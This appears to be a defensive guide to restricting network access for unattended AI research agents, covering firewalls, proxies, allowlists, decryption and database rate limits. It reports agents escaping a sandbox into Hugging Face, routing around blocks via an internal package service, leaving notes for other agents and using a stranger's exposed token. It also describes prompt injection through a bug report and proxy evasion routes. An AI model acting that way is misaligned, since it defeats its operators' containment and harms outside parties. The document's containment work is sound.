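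The order of the proxy's checks also matters. Tracekit Box doesn't look up an unlisted name until someone has approved it, because the lookup alone would send the name to a server that the domain's owner controls. For a listed name, it looks up the address once, checks it, and connects to exactly that address. It then confirms that the name in the TLS opening message matches the one the script asked for before forwarding any data.

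| Checkpoint | What is visible there | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| DNS server | Host name | Lookups of unlisted names, but not connections to a known address |
| Firewall | IP address, port, transport protocol | Whole machines, ports or protocols |
| Proxy without decryption | Host name, port, amount of data | Unlisted domains |
| Proxy with decryption | All of the above, plus path, method and content | Particular pages, uploads, requests that contain a secret |
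| Destination | The whole request | Whatever its owner doesn't accept |

### Closing every other route

A proxy filters only the traffic that goes through it. Programs usually find the proxy through environment variables, which are settings that each process passes on to the processes it starts. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report on training software-engineering agents, points out that the model can read these variables and unset them. It describes proxy configuration as "connectivity, not containment". The configuration directs well-behaved programs to the proxy, but something else has to block the other routes out. In the system the report describes, the network blocks all direct outbound traffic. A sandbox can use only its connection back to the training program and a package proxy that requires authentication.

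In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Codex internet access not working*, a user had switched on internet access for Codex, but the tests still failed with a network-unreachable error. Another user replied that the program had to use the proxy setting. The program had apparently tried to connect directly and been blocked, as it should be on a confined network.

Tracekit Box gives its microVM no network card. The only way out is a channel to a program on the host, so the agent has nothing to reconfigure. Winninger instead uses firewall rules in the host's kernel. One permanent set of rules stops the agent's account from reaching private networks, whichever sandbox it runs in. Two more sets, which exist only during a session, restrict the container and the virtual machine to the proxy, though the virtual machine can also send a few housekeeping messages. The proxy only allows connections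 to port 443 on hosts on its list. Winninger turned off the firewall inside the virtual machine because the host does all the filtering.

In Winninger's setup, the rule against private networks also blocked the proxy, which had a private address, so he had to add a narrow exception. Many operators will run into the same problem. On Linux, a later rule that allows traffic doesn't help if another set of rules has already rejected it.

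Software settings can mislead users about whether network restrictions are in force. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate switches for Codex on a user's own computer. One gives commands network access, and the other sends their traffic through a filtering proxy. Turning on only the proxy is safe because the network stays off. But if the user turns on network access without the proxy, commands get unrestricted direct connections, even if the user has written a list of permitted domains.

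### Filtering by address, domain, URL and method

Filtering by address is the hardest method to evade, because every connection needs an address. DeepSeek's DSec platform uses eBPF for this, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. The training framework specifies which domains or package mirrors a task may use. In one example, it permits PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, and denies npm, the equivalent for JavaScript. According to Huang and colleagues, each sandbox has its own eBPF programs, which enforce these permissions by IP address, port and protocol. DSec can change them while the sandbox runs.

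Addresses don't correspond neatly to websites. Large hosting companies serve thousands of sites from the same addresses, and a site's address can change at any time. This is less of a problem for DeepSeek's own package mirrors, because all the copies of a mirror share one fixed address. To allow access to a public database, an operator would have to keep the list of addresses up to date and might also allow unrelated sites.

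Domain names are easier to maintain, and most products for coding agents use them, but the same entry can match different hosts in different products. In Codex's local settings, `example.com` matches only that host, `*.example.com` matches only its subdomains, and `**.example.com` matches both. GitHub says that in its Copilot agent's settings, `example.com` also matches all its subdomains. An operator who copies a list from Codex to Copilot may therefore allow many more hosts than intended.

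URL rules are narrower still. GitHub lets an administrator permit a single path, such as one project's folder on a package server, and everything below it, while other projects on the same server stay blocked. This is useful when a domain hosts many people's work and the agent needs only one person's.

A method rule limits which HTTP methods a request may use. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option to permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve a resource or information about it, and to block methods such as POST, PUT and DELETE. This prevents ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry data out in its URL. The rule can also block legitimate work, since some scientific databases accept searches by POST.

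### What decryption makes possible, and what it costs

HTTPS encrypts a request's path and method, so a proxy can filter on them only if it decrypts the request. To do this, the proxy gives the script a certificate it generated in place of the website's. It then decrypts the request, applies the rules, and sends the request to the website over a separate encrypted connection. The script accepts the proxy's certificate only if the operator has configured the software in the sandbox to trust certificates from the proxy.

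OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, the documentation for Codex's local proxy, explains that the proxy must decrypt HTTPS requests to check their HTTP methods. If a user limits the methods but leaves decryption off, the proxy blocks all HTTPS requests. With decryption on, the user can write rules for particular hosts, for example to allow POST only under one path. If a host has rules, the proxy blocks any request to it that matches none of them. Winninger notes that NVIDIA's OpenShell, another sandbox for coding agents, also has to decrypt traffic to apply its method and path rules.

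Decryption also addresses a weakness of domain filtering. Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic and relies on the host name that the client supplies. Anthropic warns that sandboxed code may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the allowlist. Tracekit Box's comparison of names closes part of this gap, but the encrypted request can still name another site on the same servers, and a proxy can detect this only by decrypting the request.

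The main drawback of decrypting traffic is that the proxy handles everything in readable form, including passwords and unpublished data, so a flaw in the proxy exposes all of it. Winninger decided against decryption to keep the proxy from reading the contents, and accepted coarser rules.

Decrypting traffic also breaks programs that accept only their own list of certificates, so the operator has to configure each of them or leave its destination undecrypted. On hosts where Tracekit Box adds a secret to requests, it blocks WebSocket connections, which programs use for continuous two-way communication, and partial responses, which let a program resume an interrupted download. Without partial responses, an agent that fetches files of many gigabytes might have serious trouble.

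To limit the damage, Tracekit Box by default decrypts traffic only for hosts that need a secret. Each sandbox gets its own certificate authority, valid only for those hosts, so a stolen signing key could not be used to impersonate any other site to that sandbox. Selective decryption seems a sensible default, and an operator can add other destinations where a path rule, a method rule or a complete record of requests is worth the trouble.

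### Private addresses and cloud metadata

Allowlists usually cover the public internet, but the machines nearest to the sandbox can be more dangerous to expose. Printers, file servers and administration pages at private addresses on a local network often accept requests from any machine that can reach them. A program on a rented server can also query the cloud provider's metadata service, at a fixed address, for information about the server, which can include temporary credentials for the operator's cloud account.

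A harmless-looking name can point to any of these addresses, so blocking them in the allowlist alone is not enough. Codex's proxy also checks the address each name resolves to. It blocks a name that resolves to a private address even if the name is on the allowlist, and a wildcard rule doesn't count as an exception. The proxy also blocks the request if the lookup fails or takes too long.

The owner of a domain may get past the proxy's check by pointing the name to a public address during the check and to a private one a moment later, when the proxy connects. This is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends adding controls at a lower layer, such as a firewall, if hostile DNS is a concern. Tracekit Box avoids the problem by connecting to the address it has already checked.

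Tracekit Box also blocks connections to the metadata addresses of several cloud providers and to the host's own addresses, even if the allowlist includes them. A cloud server's public address may not appear in its own network settings, in which case the operator has to enter it by hand. The Arctic-SWE system blocks metadata services in the network, and every sandbox tests the block when it starts.

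### What the products do by default

Codex cloud is the most restrictive of the common coding products. Setup scripts, which install what a project needs, have full internet access. Before the agent starts, Codex turns off internet access and leaves it off unless the user enables it for that project. It also removes the project's secrets before the agent starts, so only the setup scripts can use them.

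Users who turn on network access can start with an empty list, a preset called "Common dependencies", or no restriction. Many of the preset's roughly 70 domains are narrow, such as the Python package sites, but it also includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, where many people can publish material. It includes none of the protein databases.

GitHub's Copilot agent has internet access from the start, limited by a firewall that allows a recommended list of destinations. The list covers package repositories, container registries, certificate authorities and sites for downloading web browsers. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot posts a warning with the address and the command that tried to reach it. The warning makes a missing entry much easier to find than on METR's platform.

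| System | Default while the agent works | Finest built-in rule | What to check before an unattended run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | No internet access | Domain and method | Whether the preset list admits broad domains |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | Recommended list plus GitHub's own hosts | URL path | MCP servers and setup steps, which the firewall doesn't cover |
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | The user decides about each new domain | Domain | What happens when nobody answers or the sandbox can't start |
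| DSec | The training framework sets rules for each sandbox | Address, port and protocol | Which services share a permitted address |

GitHub says that its firewall is not a comprehensive security solution and that sophisticated attacks may get past it. The firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool.

Claude Code needs the most changes for an overnight run because its defaults assume that a person is present. It prompts the user when a command tries to reach a new domain. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may request to run it outside. Anthropic provides a setting for each case, so an operator can block unlisted domains automatically, treat a missing sandbox as a fatal error, and disable retries outside the sandbox.

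### Changing access during the run

An agent rarely needs the same network access throughout its work. Installing software requires access to package sites, while training a model on files already on disk may require no network at all. Switching access off during stages that don't need it takes little effort and leaves less time for something to go wrong.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes an idea to a finished paper in 23 stages and runs the experiments in Docker containers. Under the default policy, `setup_only`, the container has network access while it installs packages and fetches data. Firewall rules then turn the network off before the experiment script starts, so the experiment cannot send results out or download results that somebody else has computed. The other policies allow no access at any time, access for Python packages only, or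 full access.

The offline stage is practical because the container image includes more than 80 scientific packages and a few popular datasets are available in read-only folders. Even so, some of the failed runs that the AutoResearchClaw team examined had missing packages or could not load a planned dataset.

The experiment can run without a network because the system searches the literature beforehand and later checks each citation against services such as CrossRef and Semantic Scholar, in separate stages that have network access. This separation assumes that the experiment won't turn out to need more data partway through. If it does, starting again loses little time because the default limit is only 5 to 10 minutes, but restarting a 24-hour run could lose many hours of work.

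AutoResearchClaw applies the firewall rules inside the container, so they last only as long as the experiment's code lacks the right to change them. Running the container under an ordinary account helps, but rules on the host would be stronger because they would not depend on the code's permissions inside the container.

Limiting network access to certain phases also gives no protection during those phases. A package can run its own code during installation, and a downloaded file can contain planted instructions that the agent reads later. The online phases therefore need an allowlist as well. DSec combines both methods by changing a sandbox's allowlist as the task moves from one stage to the next.

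### What a permitted destination lets through

An allowlist controls which machines the agent can contact. It has little control over what they exchange.

Data can leave through any permitted destination that accepts it. An agent allowed to download code from github.com may also be able to upload files there to someone else's account. Anthropic warns that allowing such broad domains can create paths for data theft. According to its documentation, Tracekit Box likewise controls which destinations an agent can contact but not what it sends to them. Decrypting traffic helps the proxy detect obvious cases, such as a known password in a request, but is much less useful against data that the agent has summarized or encoded, because the proxy has no fixed text to search for.

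Unwanted material can also come in through approved sites. A domain name identifies who runs a website, but on a large site someone else usually wrote the page. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report on GitHub that contains a hidden instruction. When a user asks Codex to fix the bug, the agent follows the instruction and sends the description of the latest code change to an outside server. An allowlist that excluded that server would stop the data from leaving, but the agent would still read the instruction because the report is on a permitted site. The instruction could also ask for something that needs no network access, such as a small change to the code.

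The operator therefore gains more from choosing narrow destinations than from filtering broad ones. A database where a small team of curators approves the entries is a better choice than a site where anyone can open an account. Since the protein-stability agent's sandbox holds no credentials, the most that could leak through a permitted destination is the training measurements and the agent's own work.

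### The case for complete disconnection

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sandbox during an internal test of their hacking abilities and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test deliberately encouraged advanced attacks, and OpenAI had left out the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Gold reported in *What went wrong* for CNN that the sandbox had very limited network access, which let the models install resources from third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. Neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew that it had a flaw.

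Rafe Pilling, director of threat intelligence at the security company Sophos, said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* that such a test should be run "completely air-gapped away from the internet", meaning that no network connects the machines to the outside. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that companies should be more aggressive about sandboxing, even if engineers have to fly to a data center and plug in there. She also wanted companies to be able to cut off a model's network access by hand.

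The argument is hard to fault for tests like OpenAI's. Even a short allowlist leaves some risk, because every permitted destination is a program that the agent can send data to, and any such program may have an unknown flaw. The risk is especially high when the model is good at finding flaws and has instructions to look for them.

Disconnecting an agent from the network also makes its scores more trustworthy when the answers are online. Arctic-SWE tested a model on software bugs with the network open and each project's full history available. The pass rate rose from 50% to 65% over 60 trials. Of the 39 successful attempts, 7 had fetched source code over the network and 17 had found the official fix in the project's history. That history was on the local disk, so disconnection would have solved only part of the problem.

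Much research can't be done offline. OpenAI's own test needed software that wasn't in the sandbox. An agent that studies the literature has to search it, and may not know which paper it needs until it has read another. Even in software engineering, where most work is local, the Arctic-SWE team had to exclude 9 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, because their official tests contact outside websites. Models had solved all nine with network access, but the tests always timed out offline.

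Nine tasks out of 500 is a small loss, and a team that trains coding agents should accept it. The loss is far greater for a research agent that depends on current databases. A well-chosen allowlist can also provide much of the benefit of disconnecting an agent. The Arctic-SWE paper cites an audit by the coding company Cursor, which found that in 57% of improper solutions, the agent had found the official fix on the public web. Cursor cleared the project histories and limited network access to an allowlist of package collections, and one leading model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

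A full air gap is possible only if the operator can run the model on its own machines. If the operator accesses the model over the internet, the harness needs a connection even when the sandbox has none. For most such operators, the closest alternative is a sandbox with no network access and a harness outside it.

Whether an agent gets network access should depend on its task and how much harm it could cause outside its environment. Tests of hacking ability, especially with the usual safeguards off, should run on disconnected machines. The protein-stability agent has an ordinary scientific task that requires several public databases, so a short allowlist is reasonable.

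### An ordered rule set for the protein-stability agent

The host's firewall applies the first two rules below, and a proxy outside the virtual machine applies the rest. Each request goes through the rules in order until one allows or refuses it. The names in capitals are placeholders. The database entries depend on the hosts and methods each service uses.

| Order | Where | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
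| 1 | Firewall | Allow the virtual machine to connect to `PROXY_ADDRESS` on `PROXY_PORT` | The proxy has a private address, so this has to come before rule 2 |
| 2 | Firewall | Drop all other traffic from the virtual machine, including DNS and IPv6 | Closes every direct route, including those to private networks and metadata services |
| 3 | Proxy | Refuse everything if the allowlist or the log is unavailable | Makes the proxy fail closed |
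| 4 | Proxy | Allow `MIRROR_ADDRESS` on `MIRROR_PORT` | Gives the package mirror an exact exception to rule 6 |
| 5 | Proxy | Refuse any destination except `UNIPROT_HOST`, `PDB_HOST` and `PAPERS_HOST`, without looking it up | Keeps unlisted names from reaching outside DNS servers |
| 6 | Proxy | Look up the name once, refuse private, metadata and operator-owned addresses, and connect only to the address checked | Prevents a permitted name from leading to an internal machine |
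| 7 | Proxy | Refuse any port except 443, and any connection whose TLS name is hidden or different | Prevents a permitted name from serving as a cover for another |
| 8 | Proxy | Decrypt the request, allow `DATABASE_METHODS` on `DATABASE_PATHS`, and log the full URL | Limits what the agent can do at each database and records what it opened |
| 9 | Proxy | Refuse everything else and log the reason | Shows the operator which entries are missing |

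The allowlist contains no model provider because the harness makes the model calls from outside the sandbox. Deleting rule 1 cuts off the whole virtual machine at once, which gives the operator the manual switch that Ji recommends. The firewall also has to close open connections, since some firewalls let them continue after a rule changes.

Rule 8 is the only rule that requires decryption. Limiting destinations alone would not require it, but the operator also needs a record of what the agent opened, in case that included the held-out measurements. Without decryption, the log would show only that the agent contacted Semantic Scholar several hundred times. Setting up decryption takes moderate effort. The operator has to install the proxy's certificate in the virtual machine and also point Python's `requests` library to it, because `requests` comes with its own list of trusted certificates.

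The agent alternates between reading papers and training models, so AutoResearchClaw's fixed phases don't suit the main part of the run, but they do suit the end. After the 24 hours, the operator can delete rule 1, give the agent's finished program the list of held-out mutations, and have it make its predictions offline. The program then can't look up the answers, but it could still contain answers that the agent found earlier, which is another reason to read the log.

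A group that rents a GPU server can't set firewall rules on the host, which belongs to the cloud provider. It can use the provider's network controls instead and run the proxy on a second, small server. These controls don't always block requests to the metadata service, which runs inside the provider's own system. The operator should turn that service off where possible, and in any case give the GPU server no cloud permissions, so that no credentials are available through the service.

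## Keeping scientific databases reachable

The rule set for the protein-stability agent still has placeholders for the databases' hosts, paths and methods. Ready-made allowlists are little help in filling them in, because most were written for software development. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset for Codex omits UniProt, the Protein Data Bank, Semantic Scholar, the preprint server arXiv and the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). It even omits CRAN, the main package collection for the statistics language R.

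An agent with this preset can install a protein-analysis library but can't download protein data. Deriving the allowlist from the study itself is a better solution than allowing all domains, which is quick but gives up the protection.

### Finding every host a query touches

OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take trial and error. The operator can do most of this before the run:

1. List the databases and what the agent will do with each one, such as search it, look up known records or download files.
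2. Run one query of each kind on a test machine, through a proxy that logs every host, including redirects and download links.
3. Write a rule for each host, with the narrowest path and the fewest methods that the queries need.
4. Repeat the queries inside the sandbox with the rules on, and check that a request to an unlisted host fails.
5. Log refused requests during the run and have a person review them.

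The second step usually turns up unexpected hosts. RCSB PDB, the US organization that distributes the Protein Data Bank, lists several hosts for this one database in its *File Download Services*. Structure files come from `files.rcsb.org`, compact binary versions from `models.rcsb.org`, electron density maps from `maps.rcsb.org` and groups of similar sequences from `cdn.rcsb.org`. Searches go to `search.rcsb.org`, which returns only identifiers and basic metadata, so a script has to request further details from `data.rcsb.org`. Finding a set of structures, reading about them and downloading them therefore takes three hosts. UniProt also uses more than one host. Most queries go to `rest.uniprot.org`, but searches for short protein fragments run on a separate host, according to UniProt's *Peptide Search Asynchronous RESTful API*.

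A wildcard such as `*.rcsb.org` would save work, and the risk is modest when one organization controls the whole domain. A wildcard for NCBI, `*.nih.gov`, would let the agent reach a large part of a government agency's network. It is also unnecessary, because NCBI's query tools are all in one folder on one host.

A host missing from the allowlist can cause errors that are hard to notice. Liu and colleagues' AutoResearchClaw, for example, deletes references that its citation check classifies as hallucinated. If a firewall blocked some of the services the check relies on, the system could misclassify a genuine reference and delete it. The blocked requests would appear in the proxy's log but not in the finished paper.

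Allowlists also go out of date. On September 12, 2023, *RCSB PDB file downloads DNS changes* (Duarte, 2023) gave users one week's notice that some old download addresses would stop working. RCSB PDB has since dropped the FTP download protocol and switched off an old service for aligning sequences, according to its list of announcements. The operator should therefore rerun the test queries before every long run.

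### Hosts, methods, keys and rate limits

Programs query these databases through APIs, which are web addresses that return data in a form software can read. Most providers limit how many requests a user can send in a given time. A program that exceeds the limit usually gets error 429, "too many requests".

NCBI's *Entrez Programming Utilities Help* (2010) describes the E-utilities, which search 38 databases of sequences, genes, structures and biomedical papers. *The UniProt website API* (Ahmad, da Costa Gonzales and colleagues, 2025) describes UniProt's interface, which needs no login. Duarte's announcement *Request rate limits* (2025) gives the current rate limit for the Protein Data Bank. arXiv has a separate host for bulk metadata, listed in *Open Archives Initiative (OAI)*.

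| Service | Hosts | Methods | Key | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI E-utilities | `eutils.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov`, under `/entrez/eutils/` | GET; POST for very long lists of identifiers | Optional, one per account | 3 requests a second per IP address, or 10 with a key |
| UniProt | `rest.uniprot.org` | GET; POST to submit an identifier-mapping job | None | Ahmad and colleagues give no figure per second; 100,000 identifiers per mapping job |
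| Protein Data Bank | `search.rcsb.org`, `data.rcsb.org`, `files.rcsb.org` | GET or POST for searches and data queries; GET for files | None | 500 requests per 10 seconds for searches and data; none for static files |
| arXiv | `export.arxiv.org` for queries, `oaipmh.arxiv.org` for bulk metadata | GET | None so far | 1 request every 3 seconds, over 1 connection, for all of a user's machines together |
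| Semantic Scholar | `api.semanticscholar.org` | Confirm with test queries | Check the current terms | Check the current terms |

The Semantic Scholar row is only a starting point, and the operator has to confirm the details before writing a rule.

The sources conflict on the Protein Data Bank's rate limits. RCSB PDB's guide to its data interface still states that there is no limit on the request rate, although Duarte announced a limit of 50 requests per second for that interface in September 2025. RCSB PDB has edited the guide since that announcement, adding a cap of 1,000 identifiers per batch that took effect in April 2026. The announcement is still safer to follow, because it gives a specific number and RCSB PDB's *Web APIs Overview* also describes rate limits on all the APIs. The overview recommends starting with "a handful of requests per second", far below the announced limit.

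EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, allows each user 200 requests a second on its Proteins API, which supplies UniProt data from `www.ebi.ac.uk`. That limit doesn't apply to `rest.uniprot.org`, although it is easy to mistake it for UniProt's own.

The arXiv row may change soon. In May 2026, Maltzan reported very high use of the arXiv API, postponed any increase in its rate limits and wrote that arXiv would likely introduce API keys (*Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, 2026).

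A program sends NCBI's key as part of the URL. The proxy for the protein-stability agent adds the key and logs full URLs, so it should mask the key in the log.

### Queries that a read-only rule blocks

The HTTP method doesn't reliably show whether a request changes anything. Some services use POST for ordinary queries, often because the query is too long to fit in a URL, so a rule that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS can stop an agent from reading those databases.

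UniProt's identifier mapping is the clearest case. Databases use different names for the same protein, and a mapping job translates a list from one naming system to another. The protein-stability agent might use it to find the UniProt entries for 300 Protein Data Bank structures. A job has three stages:

1. The script sends the list to `/idmapping/run` and gets a job number.
2. It asks for the job's status at `/idmapping/status/`, followed by the job number, until the job is done.
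3. It downloads the results, which UniProt keeps for up to seven days.

The first stage of a UniProt ID mapping job uses POST, both in ToolUniverse, a toolkit that connects agents to scientific databases, and in analytics-core's *Uniprot ID mapping using Python*, whose code comes from UniProt's help page. A read-only rule therefore blocks every mapping job, while ordinary lookups on the same host keep working. The agent could easily conclude that UniProt is broken. The operator can fix this by allowing POST on `/idmapping/run` and GET on everything under `/idmapping/`, since the results address can vary with the target database.

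The Protein Data Bank's search interface accepts both GET and POST, so a read-only rule doesn't disable it. With GET, the script encodes the whole query in the URL. Existing programs written to use POST may still fail. In its overview, RCSB PDB tells programmers to use POST for GraphQL, a query language for fetching several kinds of data at once, although the GraphQL interface also accepts GET. If POST is allowed on `/rcsbsearch/v2/query` and `/graphql`, these programs don't have to be rewritten.

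NCBI's tools let some large jobs avoid POST. A search can store its list of results on NCBI's server, and the script can then download the records in batches by GET without sending the identifiers back.

These exceptions add little risk, because the extra data that POST lets the agent send goes to the database's own server. A GET request can be riskier. One kind of structure search at the Protein Data Bank accepts the address of a file anywhere on the public web, so that users can search with structures that aren't in the archive. RCSB PDB's server then fetches the file, which sends a request to a machine that isn't on the operator's allowlist. If the study doesn't need this feature, the proxy should refuse searches that contain an outside address.

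### Forty agents behind one address

Agents that each stay within a rate limit can exceed it together. Suppose the research group runs 40 agents, and each sends NCBI one request a second, well within the limit of 3. NCBI counts requests by IP address, and all 40 agents use the same proxy, so NCBI receives 40 requests a second from one address. That is about 13 times the limit without an API key and 4 times the limit with one.

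Agents that exceed NCBI's request limit would at first get error messages. If they keep exceeding it, NCBI may block their IP address, which could also cut off colleagues who share it. NCBI says it tries to contact the developers before blocking an address, if their requests include an email address. To end a block, the developers have to register the name of their software and an email address.

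A limit inside each agent's software doesn't solve this problem. SkillsMP's *scienceskillscommon* describes a shared package from Science Skills, Google DeepMind's collection of database tools for agents. The package combines rate limiting, retries and exponential backoff (waiting longer after each failed attempt). This works well for one agent, but if 40 sandboxes each have their own copy, each copy may count only its own requests.

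The proxy should count the requests, because they all pass through it. If 40 agents share NCBI's limit of 10 requests a second, each gets one every 4 seconds. arXiv's limit of one request every 3 seconds gives each agent one every 2 minutes, and arXiv forbids using more machines to get around the limit. The proxy should hold a request until its turn comes rather than return an error, because an agent that gets an error may start looking for a way around it.

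The agents can also send fewer requests. The time a download takes is at least the number of records divided by the number of records per request and the requests per second. Suppose the agents need 200,000 records from NCBI:

| Records per request | Number of requests | Time at 3 a second | Time at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 18.5 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 200 | 1,000 | 5.6 minutes | 100 seconds |

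A key makes the download about 3 times faster, while batching makes it 200 times faster. NCBI says one request can return several hundred records, so batches of 200 are realistic. The actual times will be longer, because a response with 200 records takes a while to arrive. Without batching, the download would take almost a quarter of a 24-hour run even with a key.

If batching isn't enough, NCBI may grant a higher limit to users who document why they need it, but only for the E-utilities. Two other NCBI services, Datasets and dbGaP, stay at 10 requests a second. NCBI also asks users to run large jobs on weekends or between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. Eastern time on weekdays, which is easy for an agent that works overnight.

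Paged search is the safer way to download many UniProt records in an unattended run. Each page holds up to 500 results, and if the connection breaks, a script can continue from the last page it received. UniProt can also send up to 10 million results in a single stream, but if that connection breaks, the whole download has to start again.

### Live access, a cache, a snapshot or a query tool

In the setup described so far, the agent queries each database directly through the proxy. The operator can also store a local copy of the database, provide a tool that accepts only certain queries, or have the proxy keep copies of what it fetches.

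| Method | Freshness | Reproducibility | Storage | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live access | Current | Poor, unless the log records the database release | Almost none | The agent composes requests to an outside server |
| Caching proxy | As old as the stored copy | Good, if the operator keeps the copies | Only what the agents fetched | Only requests without a stored copy go out |
| Local snapshot | Fixed on the day of copying | Best | Possibly very large | No outside requests |
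| Narrow query tool | Same as the source behind it | Same as the source behind it | Almost none | The agent controls only a few values |

A 24-hour run rarely needs up-to-the-minute data. UniProt updates every 8 weeks and the Protein Data Bank every week, so a cached record will usually match the live one. RCSB PDB advises users to cache repeated queries between weekly updates. The literature changes faster, and arXiv updates its bulk metadata every night.

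Live access is also less reliable than it seems. *Rate exceeded?* (Idrissi, 2025) reports that a user's script, which usually fetched 2 or 3 arXiv records a day, got the message "Rate exceeded" in November 2025. *Rate limit issue* (Maltzan, 2026) describes several days in June 2026 when, after a rise in traffic, responses were slow, the server returned errors and limits took effect too early. Such disruptions can delay an agent for hours even if it follows every rule.

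If another researcher needs to repeat the analysis, the operator has to know which version of the data the agent used. UniProt includes the release number and date in the headers of each response, so the proxy only has to save them. The Protein Data Bank has kept yearly snapshots since 2004, which suit studies that don't need the newest structures.

The storage a local copy needs depends on how much of the database the study uses. In early 2025, UniProt's main database had about 253 million entries, but curators had reviewed only about 573,000 of them, or 0.2%. A snapshot of the reviewed entries is enough for many studies. NCBI also offers a local copy of PubMed, its index of biomedical papers, for large text-mining projects.

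The operator should make the snapshot on another machine before the run and attach it to the virtual machine as a read-only disk. wwPDB, the international partnership that maintains the Protein Data Bank, gives commands in *PDB Archive Downloads* for copying the archive with `rsync`, a program that copies only files that have changed. These commands use `rsync`'s own protocol and port, so a proxy that allows only HTTPS would block the transfer.

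A narrow query tool limits what the agent can ask. ToolUniverse's *Uniprot Idmapping Tools* describes one that accepts a list of identifiers, the names of two databases, a species number and limits on the results. The agent can't supply a web address, so the harness can run this tool outside the sandbox without the risk that a general "fetch" tool would pose.

*UniProt Database Access*, a Science Skills guide republished by Remote OpenClaw, tells the agent to always use the provided Python script. As with proxy settings, the agent can ignore this instruction unless the operator blocks direct access to UniProt and runs the script where the agent can't edit it.

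A narrow tool limits the queries an agent can run. The Protein Data Bank's search language can combine text, sequence, chemistry and three-dimensional shape in a single query. A tool with five parameters can't offer every such combination, and its developer can't predict which one an agent will need mid-study.

A narrow tool for UniProt is especially useful for the protein-stability agent, because UniProt entries can include the results of experiments in which researchers changed individual amino acids, and some may reveal the held-out measurements. UniProt lets a program choose which fields a response contains, so the tool can return sequences and identifiers without those results. The agent can search the Protein Data Bank live and download structures through a cache. The literature search also has to be live.

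### The missing protein file

Even a carefully tested allowlist will sometimes leave out something the agent needs. This happened in several of OpenAI's training runs in May 2026, which the company described in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it couldn't reach them because its internet access was blocked. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the internal service that supplied software packages. The attempt failed but left a file there.

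On May 12, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't access. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

The next day, another agent in the same training experiment needed the same file. This one had internet access through a web cache. It searched public sources for the file's name, its digest (a short code computed from the contents), the protein sequence and related source code. When that failed, it guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and searched there, using a stranger's access token that was already exposed online. Other agents found similar notes on Artifactory and began to answer them, starting the message board that later played a part in the breach.

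The agents' conduct was the serious problem, but it began with a mistake in task preparation that any research group can make. A missing input should produce a clear error, but that alone may not be enough, since the agent on May 8 kept trying after the network had blocked it. The agent also needs a permitted next step, including a way to request access, and the grading must not score an honest "I can't finish this" below a forbidden solution.

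Operators can find many missing inputs before the run starts. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) presents Scientist World, a collection of research tasks for agents. One agent packages each task by replacing every local file with a script that downloads it and listing everything the experiments depend on. The package has to rebuild and run from a fresh copy. An operator with an allowlist should do this test inside the sandbox, under the same network rules as the real run, because a file that downloads on the developer's machine may be unreachable for the agent.

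During the run, the agent has to be able to tell why a request failed, and the databases' own responses can be misleading. A Protein Data Bank search with no matches returns code 204 and no content, which a careless script may treat as a failure. The GraphQL interface returns code 200, "OK", even when a query contains an error, and describes the error only in the text of the response. The operator can't do much about these responses, but can make sure the proxy's own refusals are unmistakable.

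For the protein-stability agent, a refusal message could state that the host isn't on the allowlist, that the agent should not look for another route, and that it can call `request_access` with the file's name and the reason the agent needs it. The harness passes the request to a person, who can change the allowlist from outside the sandbox. If nobody answers, as is likely at 3 a.m., the agent continues with work that doesn't need the file. If no such work remains, it ends the run with the status "blocked: missing input" and leaves the rest of the $300 unspent.

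Most failures won't need a person. If 4 of the 300 structures fail to download, the agent can first check the list of removed entries on `data.rcsb.org` to see whether the Protein Data Bank has withdrawn them. It can then drop any that were withdrawn, record the reason in its report and carry on.

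## Securing package mirrors, caches and credentials

The protein-stability agent's rule set has one exception for a machine on the operator's own network, the package mirror. A mirror is a server that stores copies of Python packages so that sandboxes don't have to download them from the public collection. The mirror gets new packages from the internet, so if the agent can make the mirror send a request for it, the agent can reach the internet even though the firewall blocks every direct route. This is transitive access, in which a sandbox can reach whatever the services it uses can reach.

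OpenAI learned from the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face that its sandboxes, which had no direct internet access, could still reach the internet through shared services, cloud systems and private network links.

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe how their team at IBM Research carried out authorized attacks on two proprietary agent products in 2025. One product fixed bugs in GitHub projects. From inside its container, the testers could reach internal cloud storage that held copies of subscribed projects, including projects the agent wasn't working on.

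### Drawing the graph of reachable services

An allowlist shows only the first step out of the sandbox. To find the later steps, the operator can draw a graph:

1. List everything the sandbox can contact, along with shared folders and any tools that run outside the sandbox on the agent's behalf.
2. For each service, list every machine that its host can connect to. Go by what the firewall permits, not by what the software normally does, because an agent that exploits a flaw can make the software do something else.
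3. Repeat this for each new machine until every path ends, either at a machine with no further connections or at one the operator doesn't control.
4. For each connection, note the credential it uses, who else uses the service, and whether anything from a request stays there afterward.
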